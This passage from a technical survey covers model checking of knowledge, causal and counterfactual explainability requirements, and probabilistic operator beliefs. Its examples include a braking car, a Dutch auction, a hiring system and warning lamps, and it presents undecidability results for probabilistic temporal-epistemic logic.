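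A second test is closer to supervision. It models part of a spacecraft or aircraft in which batteries with real-valued charge levels power redundant sensors. One question is whether an observer, who remembers a limited number of past observations, always knows when a generator has failed. The check took 1.5 seconds with no memory, 53 seconds with five past observations, and about 16 minutes with 40. The model with 40 had 20 real-valued variables and more than 500 Boolean variables. With five past observations, a version of the program that computed all the knowledge in advance did not finish within an hour.

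These times show that checking knowledge and time together can be practical on sizeable models, but they are for the less computationally demanding problems. The lazy method handles only formulas without nested knowledge, so it cannot check K_h K_a p, and its agents have at most a limited memory. Cimatti and colleagues left perfect recall to future work. MCMAS accepts K_h K_a p but has no perfect recall unless the modeller builds a memory into the agents' states by hand.

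Tools for perfect recall still work on smaller systems. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) built a prototype for synchronous agents that remember everything. Its language can also refer to the causes of an event. In tests on classic games and an auction, the prototype could verify systems with up to several thousand states.

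## Checking that an operator can know why the machine acted

A driver whose car brakes by itself can feel the braking but may not know whether the car has detected ice or an obstacle. Bairy and Fränzle's model covers only the timing of an explanation, whereas Finkbeiner and colleagues address its content. They treat explainability as a property of the whole system: whenever a certain effect occurs, the affected agent must know what caused it. The system meets this requirement if the agent's observations, including any lamp or message the designers add, are enough to identify the cause, so it does not need a program that generates explanations.

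### What counts as a cause

Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened if some of the actions had been different. The analyst chooses an effect, a moment and a set A of actions that may change, and all other actions stay as they were. The cause is then a set of alternative courses of action:

A course of action belongs to the cause if the effect still occurs in every run that makes some or all of its changes to the actual actions.

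The smallest changes that could have prevented the effect therefore mark the boundary of the cause. Suppose a car brakes exactly when it detects ice or an obstacle, and A consists of these two detections. There are three cases:

- If the car detected only ice, removing that detection prevents the braking, so the cause is "the car detected ice".
- If it detected only an obstacle, the cause is "the car detected an obstacle".
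- If it detected both, removing either one leaves the car braking, and only removing both prevents it. The cause is "the car detected ice or an obstacle".

The clause about smaller selections matters in the first case. If an obstacle had replaced the ice, the car would still have braked. But this swap includes a smaller change, removing the ice, which alone would have prevented the braking, so the swap lies outside the cause. Without the clause, the cause would be "ice or an obstacle" in all three cases, which would explain very little.

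### Reading the requirement

For the braking car, the requirement is

G(brake → ∃C K_h (C ⇝_A brake)).

Its parts have the following meanings:

- G(brake → ...): at every moment when the car is braking, the rest must be true.
- ∃C: there is a set C of courses of action.
- K_h (...): the driver knows the statement in brackets.
- C ⇝_A brake: C is the cause of the braking when only the actions in A may change.

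The order of ∃C and K_h matters. The formula K_h ∃C (C ⇝_A brake) would mean only that the driver knows the braking has some cause, which is true of every car that brakes. With ∃C in front, the same C must be the cause in every run she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

If the car has only a lamp for "braking", the driver cannot tell whether the cause is an obstacle, ice or both, so the design fails. Suppose the designer adds a lamp for detected ice. When the car brakes and this lamp is dark, the driver knows that the cause is an obstacle. When it is lit, the car may have detected ice alone or both ice and an obstacle, so the design still fails. It passes if the designer also adds a lamp for detected obstacles. The driver then also has nested knowledge, because she knows what the machine has detected.

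Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish three versions by whose actions may change. In internal causal explainability, A contains the agent's own actions, so she learns from the cause what she could have done differently. In external causal explainability, A contains everyone else's actions, and in full causal explainability it contains all of them. They prove that a system with full explainability also has the other two. An operator who wants to know why a machine acted usually needs the external version, but the analyst still has to choose A carefully. If A contained only the machine's command to the brakes, the cause of the braking would be that command. Any driver with a "braking" lamp would know that, so the design would pass the check even if the driver didn't know why the machine gave the command.

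### The Dutch auction

The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls, so the earliest bid is the highest and wins. In the model, the auction can stay open for a while after the first bid, so a bidder may bid without realising that she is too late. If several bidders tie for the first bid, one of them wins at random.

The requirement for one bidder, h, is internal:

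G((previously open ∧ ¬open ∧ ¬won) → ∃C K_h (C ⇝_bid ¬won)).

It means that whenever the auction has just closed and she has not won, there is some C that she knows is the cause of her loss, considering only changes to her own bids.

In one run, nobody bids at step 1, Bidder 2 bids at step 2, and Bidders 2 and 3 both bid at step 3. The bidder h bids at step 4, and at step 5 the auction closes and Bidder 2 wins. What she could have done about it depends on when her first rival bid:

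| First rival bid | When she could have bid and possibly won | Cause of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | step 1 | she did not bid at step 1 |
| step 2 | step 1 or 2 | she bid at neither step 1 nor step 2 |
| step 3 | step 1, 2 or 3 | she bid at none of steps 1 to 3 |
| step 4 | step 4, as she did, or earlier | the empty set: she tied and was unlucky |

In the last row, she might have won with the same bids. The effect does not occur in every run where nothing is changed, so no course of action belongs to the cause.

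If the bids are hidden, all four rows fit what she has seen. The rows have different causes, so there is no single C for her to know, and the design fails. If all bids are visible, she knows the second row is the right one. After a lost tie, she would know her loss was due to chance.

The third design keeps the bids hidden but sends a signal to everyone when the first bid arrives. She receives it at step 2 and, since she didn't bid then, knows that a rival did. So she again knows that the second row applies. The signal gives her an internal explanation without showing her who bid.

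It does not give her an external cause. With her bid at step 4, she would have won only if Bidder 2 had not bid at step 2 or 3 and Bidder 3 had not bid at step 3. The external cause is therefore "Bidder 2 bid at step 2 or 3, or Bidder 3 bid at step 3". She can work this out if she sees all the bids, but not from the signal.

This standard is strict. Even with hidden bids, she knows that bidding at step 1 would have given her at least a tie. The requirement still fails because she does not know the complete cause, from which she could identify every step at which a bid could still have won. A bidder needs that information to decide how long to wait next time, but not if she only wants one useful piece of advice.

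### The conflict with privacy

Bidder 2 may not want the others to know about her bids. Finkbeiner and colleagues express this as G ¬K_h b₂, where b₂ means that Bidder 2 is bidding now. Hidden bids meet this requirement but not the explainability requirement, while visible bids meet only the latter. The signal meets both if there are at least three bidders. With only two, a bidder who receives the signal without having bid knows that her rival did.

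The formula requires only that h never know that Bidder 2 is bidding. This is weaker than the description given by Finkbeiner and colleagues, that h never knows whether Bidder 2 is bidding. While the auction is open and no signal has come, h knows that nobody has bid, so she knows that Bidder 2 has not, and the formula allows this.

The privacy formula also covers only the current step. Suppose there are two bidders and, when the auction closes, the auctioneer announces the time of the first bid. This design passes both checks, because the losing bidder then knows why she lost, and she never knew about a rival bid at the step when it was made. But she has still learned exactly when her rival first bid. To rule this out, the analyst has to add the past operator "once" to the formula.

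### Why the uniqueness of causes matters

The quantifier ∃C ranges over sets of infinite sequences. There are infinitely many of these sets, so a program cannot try them one by one. Model checking is undecidable for a logic that can quantify freely over sets of runs.

Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid this by allowing C only in statements of the form "C is the cause of this effect". Once the run, the moment, the effect and the set A are fixed, there is exactly one cause. The program therefore only has to check that the cause is the same in all runs the agent cannot distinguish, rather than search for a suitable C.

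These causes can still be infinite sets, so the program compares them element by element. For the causes to be the same, every possible course of action must belong to the cause in all of the indistinguishable runs or in none of them. In the auction with hidden bids, the course of action "bid at steps 2 and 4" belongs to the cause if the first rival bid came at step 1, because the bidder still loses, but not if it came at step 3, because she then wins. This one mismatch is enough to show that the causes differ.

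Because the comparison involves only individual sequences, not sets of them, it can be translated into a temporal logic that quantifies over extra on-off variables. An algorithm for that logic already exists.

A preliminary version of the paper claimed that the translation was correct for every formula of the language, but a corrigendum withdraws this claim. The translation can fail for formulas such as "C is the cause of a, or C is the cause of b". In the element-by-element check, some sequences can satisfy the first half and others the second, so the check can succeed even though no single C satisfies either half. The corrected version does not allow statements about C to be negated or joined by "or". It also requires the effect to be a plain statement about events in time, without knowledge operators.

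All the requirements in the paper meet these conditions, and so does ∃C K_h K_a (C ⇝_A p), "the operator knows that the machine knows the cause of p". But an analyst cannot ask for the cause of an agent's ignorance, such as why the Therac-25 did not know that its operator had edited the data.

### The experiments

The prototype by Finkbeiner and colleagues passes the translated formula to AutoHyper, an existing model checker for properties that compare several runs. With five bidders, it gave these results on a laptop-class processor:

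| Design | Internal | External | Full | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden bids | fails (7.9 s) | fails (9.5 s) | fails (10.3 s) | passes (0.2 s) |
| visible bids | passes (7.2 s) | passes (9.5 s) | passes (10.3 s) | fails (1.2 s) |
| signal at the first bid | passes (8.0 s) | fails (9.9 s) | fails (10.4 s) | passes (0.3 s) |

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of bidders, and the checking time grows with it. The internal check with visible bids took 0.8 seconds for two bidders, 1.5 for three, 3.2 for four and 7.2 for five. If each further bidder also doubled the time, a check with 15 bidders would take about two hours.

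The second benchmark was rock paper scissors, played so that each player learns the result but not the other's choice. A player who loses with rock can infer that her opponent chose paper, so all three explainability requirements hold and the opponent's choice is not private. A popular variant adds a fourth choice, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The internal and full requirements fail in this variant because a player who loses with rock does not know whether her opponent chose paper or the well, and therefore cannot tell whether scissors or paper would have won.

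The external requirement still holds in the variant, because the player knows which of her opponent's choices she would have beaten, but she already knew that from the rules before the game began. An agent can therefore know an external explanation that is useless to her, which is another reason to look closely at which actions the analyst has put into A.

The third benchmark, matching pennies, tested larger systems. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and they all win if every coin matches. With more than two players, someone who loses cannot tell whether changing her own coin would have helped. The designers can add a signal that a player receives when hers was the only coin that did not match. The internal requirement then holds for any number of players. But a player who receives the signal also learns what everyone else chose, so this signal, unlike the one in the auction, breaks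 privacy however many players there are.

The largest version had 12 players and 4,096 transitions. The time for the explainability checks grew polynomially with the size of the system, while the time for the privacy check barely changed. By comparison, the part of the Boeing 777 autopilot that Combéfis and colleagues analysed had 66,242 transitions.

In the worst case, the method's running time is non-elementary, as it is for other methods that handle nested knowledge under perfect recall. The three explainability requirements avoid this because they contain little nesting. Checking them takes time polynomial in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula for the effect. A designer can therefore keep the checking time down by choosing a simple effect to explain, such as "the car is braking".

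### Explanations that begin with "if"

Under the auction requirement, the agent must know the whole cause. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) sets a weaker requirement, that the agent must know of at least one change that might have led to a different outcome. Its logic adds counterfactual operators to the operators for knowledge and time. The formula p ◇→ q means "if p had been true, q might have been true", and it holds if q is true in at least one of the most similar runs in which p is true.

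They illustrate it with a hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies with two attributes, a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, while a recruiter chooses a preferred value for each. The applicant receives an offer if both match. Internal counterfactual explainability is the formula

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_h ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer)),

where the large "or" runs over all pairs α, β of the applicant's possible attributes. It means that after every refusal, there is some pair with which the applicant knows she might have received an offer.

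Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT and the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If the system reveals the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that an application for sales would have succeeded. If it does not, then for all she knows, the recruiter wanted an accountant, so no single application would have succeeded in every run she considers possible. The two designs differ only in what she can know about a refusal. Her chances of an offer are the same in both, because she and the recruiter choose at the same time.

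By this more lenient standard, the auction with hidden bids would pass if the analyst listed "bid at step 1" among the alternatives, because the bidder knows that she might have won that way. But the analyst has to list the alternatives, and an auction with 20 steps allows 2^20, or about a million, bidding schedules per bidder. The other logic's quantifier over causes therefore saves a lot of writing.

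Finkbeiner and Siber also define several variants:

- In the weak version, the applicant knows that some attributes would have worked but not which ones.
- The general version also allows changes to the recruiter's preferences. If the applicant cannot qualify as an accountant and the recruiter wanted one, only the recruiter could have changed the outcome.
- In the external version, the recruiter knows which attributes would have brought the applicant an offer.

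The printed formula for the weak version does not match its description. It puts all the possible attributes into a single "if" part, joined by "or". One of them is always true in the actual run, so the most similar run that satisfies the "if" part is the actual run itself. That run contains no offer, so the formula is false after every refusal. To express the intended meaning, the "or" has to join complete counterfactuals, one for each attribute, inside the knowledge operator.

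### Which runs are most similar

Each agent in this logic has her own similarity relation, which determines the alternatives she compares with the actual run. In the hiring example, one run is at least as similar to the actual run as another if the other includes all of its changes. An analyst who thinks that "apply as a man" is no explanation for a woman can exclude every run in which her gender differs. This makes the requirement harder to satisfy, because after some refusals changing only the job would not have helped.

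Similarity causes two technical problems. The first is that there may be no run most similar to the actual one. Suppose an alarm sounds forever, and someone asks what would have happened if it had eventually stopped for good. The later the alarm stops in a run, the more similar that run is to the actual one, so no run is the most similar. Finkbeiner and Siber adopt the philosopher David Lewis's solution, in which "if p, then q would be true" holds if q is true in some run with p and in every run with p that is more similar to the actual one.

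The other problem is that two runs may not be comparable. Suppose there is neither ice nor an obstacle, and consider the claim "if there had been ice or an obstacle, the ice lamp would have been lit". A run with only ice and a run with only an obstacle each make one change, and neither change includes the other. Lewis's rule needs only one suitable run, so the run with ice makes the claim true. Finkbeiner and Siber add a stronger operator that covers every such line of alternatives, and under it the claim is false.

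### A logic that compares several runs

An analyst can check "the car stops within two seconds" on each run separately. Checking secrecy requires comparing runs, because whether a run keeps a secret depends on whether another run looks the same to the observer. A property that relates several runs is called a hyperproperty. Knowledge and counterfactuals also depend on relations between runs, so Finkbeiner and Siber translate their logic into FO[<,E], a logic designed for comparing runs.

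In FO[<,E], variables stand for points, each consisting of a run and a time. Formulas can express that a fact is true at a point, that one point comes before another in the same run (<), and that two points, possibly in different runs, have the same time (E). This is enough to express K_h p for an operator with perfect recall and a clock, because a formula can compare her observations in two runs moment by moment.

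To translate a counterfactual, the formula also has to express which alternative runs are more similar to the actual one. Every formula of Finkbeiner and Siber's logic has an equivalent in FO[<,E], and an algorithm already exists for checking an even more expressive logic on finite systems, so model checking is decidable. They believe this is the first such result for a logic in which counterfactual and temporal operators can be nested in any way, since their earlier work allowed counterfactuals only on the outside.

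The proof gives an algorithm, but its worst-case complexity is again non-elementary, and the paper has no implementation or experiments. According to the paper, the complexity is no worse than for knowledge and time alone, and the requirements it defines need only a few nested operators.

### What a pass shows about a human operator

Both logics assume an operator with perfect recall, a clock and unlimited reasoning. A design that passes therefore makes the information available, but a person may still not understand why the machine acted. A cockpit that displayed every variable of the flight computers could satisfy an external requirement for each automatic action, even if the pilots had no time to find the relevant variable.

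In the auction with visible bids, the bidder has to look through everyone's bids for the earliest. With the signal, she only has to remember when it came and whether she had already bid. Both designs meet the internal requirement, but the bidder has much less to do in the second. An analyst could test this by replacing K_h with Moses and Shamo's bounded knowledge, K̂_h, and giving the bidder a rule such as "if the signal came before I bid, I was too late". Neither paper on explainability does this, and neither reports tests with people. Finkbeiner and Siber leave it to other research to determine which explanations are relevant to a user and how to display them.

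A failure is more conclusive than a pass, since training cannot make up for information the operator never receives. Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest that future algorithms could automatically repair a design that fails by adding the smallest set of signals that makes it explainable without violating privacy.

The logics also cannot describe an operator who misunderstands the machine. The similarity relation can leave out alternatives she would not consider, but the remaining alternatives are all real runs of the system. A driver who wrongly thinks her car brakes whenever the air is cold may accept a false explanation, and describing her would require the belief operator B_h.

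The approach is also limited because the analyst needs a finite model of the machine. Finkbeiner and colleagues expect their approach to be easier to apply to systems with a readable structure, such as decision trees, than to methods that explain a black box from the outside.

Finally, both logics represent whether an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. In the auction, a bid that would have led to a tie counts as a way to avoid losing, whether the bidder's chance of winning the tie was one in two or one in a thousand. An operator who asks why a machine failed will often want to know which change would have made the failure unlikely, and answering that requires probabilities.

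## Adding probability and the loss of decidability

A warning lamp that sometimes gives false alarms and sometimes misses faults never lets the operator know whether there is a fault, because she cannot rule out a false alarm when it is lit or a missed fault when it is dark. An analyst using K_h alone would find the lamp worthless, although any operator would rather have it than not. The analyst needs probabilities to describe what the operator gains from it.

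A model of an operator and a machine can involve two kinds of probability. The first is the chance that a component fails, which belongs to the model of the machine and is the same for every observer. The second is the operator's degree of belief that the component has failed, which changes whenever she sees something new. Ordinary probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, work with the first kind. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, point out that to get the second kind from PRISM, an analyst has to write out one particular sequence of observations and condition on it. A logic with a probability operator for each agent covers all the sequences at once.

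### One reading of a lamp

Suppose a pump has a fault on 1% of the occasions when it starts. If there is a fault, its warning lamp lights with probability 95%, and if there is none, the lamp still lights with probability 2%. In 10,000 starts, the average numbers are:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| fault | 95 | 5 |
| no fault | 198 | 9,702 |

The lamp lights 293 times, and there is a fault in 95 of these cases. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly from the rates:

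Pr(fault | lit) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32.

An operator who ignored how rare faults are might have guessed that the probability of a fault when the lamp is lit is 95%. When the lamp is dark, the probability falls to 5 in 9,707, or about 0.05%.

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, provided a logic for such statements. It adds terms like Pr_h(fault) to epistemic logic, and formulas can compare sums of these terms with a number. The result for the lamp is then

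lit → Pr_h(fault) ≥ 0.32.

To define Pr_h, the analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all runs of the system. Pr_h(p) is the total prior probability of the runs that fit the operator's local state and make p true, divided by the total for all runs that fit that state. The method that Primiero and colleagues applied to flight 447 instead counts every indistinguishable state equally. With the four cells of the table as states, it would give a degree of belief of 1/2 both when the lamp was lit and when it was dark.

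If the lamp takes a second reading, independent of the first, and lights again, the operator repeats the calculation with 32% in place of 1%. Her degree of belief rises to 95.8%.

### How sure the machine is

The machine's degree of belief is itself a fact about the system, so an operator can be more or less sure of it. Suppose the pump's computer takes two readings, with the error rates given above, and remembers both. It is then 95.8% sure of a fault if both readings indicate one, 2.4% sure if only one does, and almost certain that there is no fault if neither does. A designer might require that whenever the operator's lamp is lit, she gives probability at least 0.9 to the machine being at least 0.95 sure:

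lit → Pr_h(Pr_a(fault) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.9.

The inner condition is true exactly when both readings indicate a fault. In a million starts, this happens about 9,421 times: 9,025 with a fault and 396 without. Suppose the lamp always lights in these cases, but a loose contact also lights it in one in 1,000 of the other starts, which adds about 991 cases. When the lamp is lit, the operator's probability that the machine assigns a fault a probability of at least 0.95 is therefore 9,421 / 10,412, or about 0.905, and the design passes. If the contact lit the lamp in two in 1,000 instead, the operator's probability would be about 0.83 and the design would fail.

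In the design that passes, the operator's degree of belief in a fault is about 0.87, which is lower than the machine's because the lamp might have lit by accident. The law K_h K_a p → K_h p, by which an operator who knows that the machine knows p also knows p, has no general counterpart for degrees of belief, because a machine can have a 95.8% degree of belief in something false. For example, a mechanic who has just inspected the pump and found nothing wrong can see that both readings indicate a fault. He is certain that the machine's degree of belief in a fault is 95.8%, and equally certain that there is no fault.

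### What the operator conditions on

A degree of belief depends on which information the analyst puts into the operator's local state. Suppose the lamp displays two readings one after the other, and the fault is either present for both or absent for both. An operator who remembers the first reading and one who sees only the latest reach different conclusions:

| First reading, second reading | Remembers both | Sees only the latest |
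|---|---|---|
| lit, lit | 95.8% | 32.4% |
| dark, lit | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| lit, dark | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| dark, dark | 0.003% | 0.05% |

In the second row, the operator with the better memory is less sure of the fault, which cannot happen with plain knowledge. A designer who sets a probability threshold can therefore no longer check the design for a forgetful operator and assume it also works for one who remembers more. For example, the requirement that a lit lamp make the operator at least 30% sure of a fault holds if she sees only the latest reading, but not if she remembers both.

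Fagin and Halpern's models let the analyst choose a probability space for each agent in each situation. In a 1993 paper on knowledge, probability and adversaries, Halpern and Tuttle explain the different choices as bets against different opponents. Once the pump has started, the fault is either present or absent. If the operator with one lit reading bets against somebody who has seen only what she has, odds based on 32% are fair. The same odds are unfair against a mechanic who has opened the pump, because he will offer only bets he is going to win. An analyst who conditions on what the mechanic has seen gets a probability of 0 or 1 for the fault, and can say only that the operator does not know which.

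Some facts have no probability. Suppose a mechanic fits one of two seals, and nobody can say how likely he is to pick either. Faults occur in 1% of starts with the first seal and 5% with the second. A single lit reading then means a 32% probability of a fault with the first seal and 71% with the second, and without a probability for each seal there is no sensible way to average the two figures. *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2016) uses two logical operators for such cases. One requires the probability to meet a threshold for every way of making the open choices, and the other for at least one way. In this example, "at least 30% sure of a fault" is true under the first operator, while "at least 70% sure" is true only under the second.

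### Markov chains that an agent sees in part

The lamp example ends after two readings, but a requirement such as "always" covers runs of any length. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, investigate when an algorithm can check such requirements. Their models are partially observed Markov chains, which consist of:

- a finite set of states;
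- the probability of starting in each state;
- the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step;
- what each agent observes in each state;
- which basic facts are true in each state.

The probabilities of the moves determine a prior over runs, which all the agents share and condition on their own local states. Van der Meyden and Patra consider agents that have a clock and either know only their present observation or have perfect recall. Without a clock, an agent might not know how many steps have passed, which makes it harder to say which probability distribution it should use.

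The simplest case is an operator who sees nothing except a clock. Her degree of belief that a component has failed is then just the chance that it has failed by that time. Suppose a working component fails with probability 0.1 in each hour, a failed one returns to work with probability 0.3, and it starts out working. The probability that it is in a failed state after t hours is

0.25 × (1 − 0.6^t).

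The operator's degree of belief is 0.196 after three hours and 0.218 after four, and it approaches 0.25. A program can easily check whether this value ever exceeds 0.2. The program can also establish that the value never exceeds 0.3, because after a few hours it stays too close to 0.25 to reach 0.3.

In 2006, Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko showed that this idea works for a whole logic of time and probability. Its formulas compare the probability of an event with a threshold and may quantify over times. The algorithm works for every threshold outside a set of difficult values, which the analyst can make as small as she likes but not empty. The difficult thresholds are at or near the values that the probabilities approach in the long run. In the example with one component, the formula shows that the probability always stays below 0.25. But in a chain with many states, a probability can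 swing above and below its limit by ever smaller amounts, and it is much harder to determine whether it ever equals a threshold.

That question is as hard as a famous open problem. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed combination of the k terms before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The Skolem problem asks whether any term of a given sequence is zero. Mathematicians have been unable to find an algorithm since the 1930s, except for small values of k, and they have not proved that none exists. The probabilities in a Markov chain follow such recurrences. Van der Meyden and Patra use a result by Akshay and colleagues to show that an algorithm for

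AF(Pr_h(p) = c),

with any threshold c and an operator who sees only a clock, would solve the Skolem problem. If "=" is replaced by ">", the formula expresses a related open problem, about whether all the terms of a sequence are at least zero. For the threshold c = 0, both are easy. The program only has to find out which states the system can reach, and the exact probabilities don't matter.

### The proof for an operator who remembers everything

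For an operator with perfect recall, the answer is definite. Van der Meyden and Patra prove:

No algorithm can decide, for every partially observed Markov chain, whether EF(Pr_h(p) > c) is true.

The formula means that in some possible run, the operator's degree of belief in p exceeds c at some time. It contains one agent, one basic fact and no nested beliefs. The theorem also applies to the requirement that her degree of belief always stay at or above some threshold. For instance, an algorithm that could check AG(Pr_h(safe) ≥ 0.1) could also decide whether her probability for "not safe" can ever exceed 0.9.

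The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word one letter at a time and move between finitely many states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. An automaton accepts a word if the probability that it ends in a "final" state is greater than a threshold λ. For example, an automaton might have the states "working" and "faulty" and the letters "red" and "green". It starts in "working". On "red", it moves from "working" to "faulty" with probability 1/2, and on "green" it moves back with probability 1/2. Otherwise it stays where it is. If "faulty" is the final state, the automaton ends there with probability 3/8 after reading "red, red, green", so it accepts this word if λ is less than 3/8.

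Theorists have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide for every probabilistic automaton whether it accepts any word at all. Van der Meyden and Patra turn this question into one about an operator's beliefs:

1. Each state of the Markov chain is a pair, consisting of a state of the automaton and a letter.
2. At every step, the chain picks the next letter at random, with equal probability for each. It then changes the automaton's state with the probabilities that the automaton has for that letter.
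3. The operator sees the letter but not the automaton's state. In the example, she sees a red or green light every second and has to guess the condition of a pump.
4. The fact p is true in the automaton's final states.
5. After some time, the operator has seen a sequence of letters, which forms a word. (The very first letter is ignored, because it has no effect on the automaton's state.) All words of the same length are equally likely, so this part of the calculation cancels out when she conditions on what she has seen. Her degree of belief in p is then exactly the probability with which the automaton ends in a final state after reading the word.
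6. Every word can occur. So her degree of belief can exceed λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word, counting the empty word at time 0.

If a program could always check the formula, it could also decide whether an automaton accepts at least one word, which no program can do for every automaton. The conversion is short and adds few states. According to van der Meyden and Patra, the smallest automata for which the literature directly states undecidability seem to have 25 states, so the problem arises even in machines that are not enormous. A logic of human trust in machines is undecidable for the same reason.

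### Why probabilities can hold more than sets

Without probabilities, a program can handle perfect recall by storing only the set of states the operator considers possible. For the red and green lights, there are two such sets. Before the first red light, the operator knows that the pump is working. From then on, it may or may not be working, as far as she knows. She remembers every light, but what she knows about the pump depends only on whether she has seen a red one.

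Her degree of belief is another matter. If x is her probability that the pump is faulty, a red light changes it to (1 + x)/2 and a green light to x/2. In binary notation, a red light inserts a 1 directly after the point and a green light inserts a 0:

| Lights so far | Probability of a fault | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| red, red | 3/4 | 0.11 |
| red, red, green | 3/8 | 0.011 |
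| red, red, green, red | 11/16 | 0.1011 |

The number encodes the whole sequence of lights, from the latest back to the first red one. Two different histories that begin with a red light never lead to the same number. Although the pump has only two conditions, the model therefore has in effect an unlimited memory, and there is no limit to how many degrees of belief a program would have to distinguish as time goes on.

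For this pump, it is easy to tell whether the operator's degree of belief can ever pass 0.9, because four red lights in a row take it above that threshold. But a larger automaton can keep several such numbers, and its designer can choose the probabilities so that the result passes the threshold only if two of the numbers match. If the sequence of letters encodes the steps of a computation, comparing the numbers can show whether each step follows correctly from the one before. Whether her degree of belief ever passes the threshold then depends on whether the computation ever finishes.

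This depends on both exact probabilities and unlimited time. If the analyst rounded every probability to two decimal places after each step, there would be only finitely many degrees of belief, and a program could check them all. But it would be checking a different model, because the rounding errors can add up. If she stopped after 20 steps, there would be only finitely many histories to check.

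### A fixed chain with four states

Van der Meyden and Patra also show that weakening the operator's memory does not always restore decidability. Their second construction uses a single chain of four states and an operator who sees only a clock. The undecidability comes from the formulas, which may multiply probabilities and combine probabilities from different times.

They choose the chain so that certain combinations of the four probabilities have simple values at every time t. If Pr_t(i) is the probability of being in state i at time t, then

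- x(t) = 4/3 Pr_t(2) + 8/3 Pr_t(3) = (1/2)^t;
- w(t) = 8/3 Pr_t(1) − 8/3 Pr_t(3) = t × (1/2)^t.

With these, a formula can ask whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Take n² − 2m² − 1 = 0. The corresponding formula states that there are times t and u for which

w(t)² x(u)² − 2 x(t)² w(u)² − x(t)² x(u)² = 0.

The left-hand side equals (t² − 2u² − 1) multiplied by a power of 1/2, and that power is never zero. So the formula is true exactly when the equation has a solution, and the times t = 3 and u = 2 solve it. The same translation works for any equation between polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Deciding whether such equations have solutions in the natural numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable.

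Van der Meyden and Patra give reasons for allowing such formulas. Products appear when a formula adds or compares conditional probabilities, because the analyst has to multiply out the denominators. Formulas about different times are common in security, where an eavesdropper's degree of belief often has to be the same after an exchange of messages as before. This theorem matters less for an operator's display than the one about perfect recall, because most designers want to compare one degree of belief with one threshold and do not need equations that multiply probabilities from several moments.

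A third result explains a restriction in the logic of Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko, which does not let a formula quantify over sets of times from outside a probability statement. Van der Meyden and Patra show that without this restriction, a formula can describe everything an operator has observed so far, for example by naming the set of times at which her lamp was lit. The logic could then express the beliefs of an operator with perfect recall, so it would also be undecidable.

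### Expensive and impossible

Whether Wang and Pinto's "intractable" means expensive or impossible matters, because the two call for different responses. The requirements below show the range:

| Requirement | What the operator has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| at d steps after the start, her probability of p is above c | perfect recall and a clock | decidable; up to n^d histories for n states |
| nested knowledge at any time, without probabilities or common knowledge | perfect recall and a clock | decidable; each switch between agents can add an exponential |
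| her probability of p is exactly c at some time | a clock only | open; an algorithm would solve the Skolem problem |
| her probability of p is above c at some time | perfect recall and a clock | undecidable |
| some polynomial in probabilities from different times equals zero | a clock only | undecidable |

If a problem takes exponential time or memory, a faster computer, a more compact way of storing states or a smaller model makes more cases solvable. The worst case may also be rare, as the results for 240 dining cryptographers showed for plain knowledge. If a problem is undecidable, none of these improvements can produce a program that solves every case, and engineers have no bound on the running time to help them decide when to give up.

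An undecidable problem can still have a useful one-sided test. To find out whether the operator's degree of belief in a fault can exceed 0.9 when there is no fault, a program can check all histories of one step, then two steps, then three, and so on. It can calculate each degree of belief exactly, so it will eventually find the defect if the design has one. If the design is sound, the program may run forever without certifying it, which makes the test awkward for safety work.

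An engineer may still find a proof for her own pump. If she wants a method that works for every design, she needs to know which restrictions make an algorithm possible, and whether she can still express the requirements she cares about under those restrictions.

### Limiting the time

The most direct restriction is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Huang and colleagues built this into the model checker MCK, for an agent with perfect recall and a clock. Their method checks formulas of the form X^d φ, which mean that φ is true d steps after the start. The formula φ may contain the knowledge and probability operators of one agent.

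A system with ten states can have up to 10^20 paths of 20 steps, but the program can calculate an agent's degree of belief without listing them. For each sequence of observations and each state, it stores the probability that the system produces those observations and ends in that state. To add a step, it multiplies these numbers by the probabilities of moving to each next state, adds up the results for each next state, and keeps those that fit the new observation. For a given sequence of observations, the agent's degree of belief in p is the total for the states where p is true divided by the total for all states. If each observation is one of two lamp readings, 20 steps need at most about 21 million numbers. This limit grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the program stores the numbers in decision diagrams that merge repeated parts.

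In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the extra time needed to check probabilities instead of plain knowledge varied widely. In one experiment, Alice has two secret messages and Bob obtains one without revealing which. The researchers checked whether Bob ends up certain of the message he asked for. With 35-bit messages, the model had more than 10^73 states, but the running time only doubled for about every four bits added. Checking probabilities took little longer than checking plain knowledge. With the dining cryptographers, it took much longer, and the researchers report results for only three to six cryptographers.

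The dining cryptographers protocol also shows why adding probability can be worth the extra effort. In a logic of knowledge alone, the payer is anonymous if nobody else can be certain who paid. But if one cryptographer is 99.9% sure that her neighbour paid, the neighbour has little anonymity. When Huang and colleagues used biased coins, the strictest probabilistic versions of anonymity were the first to fail.

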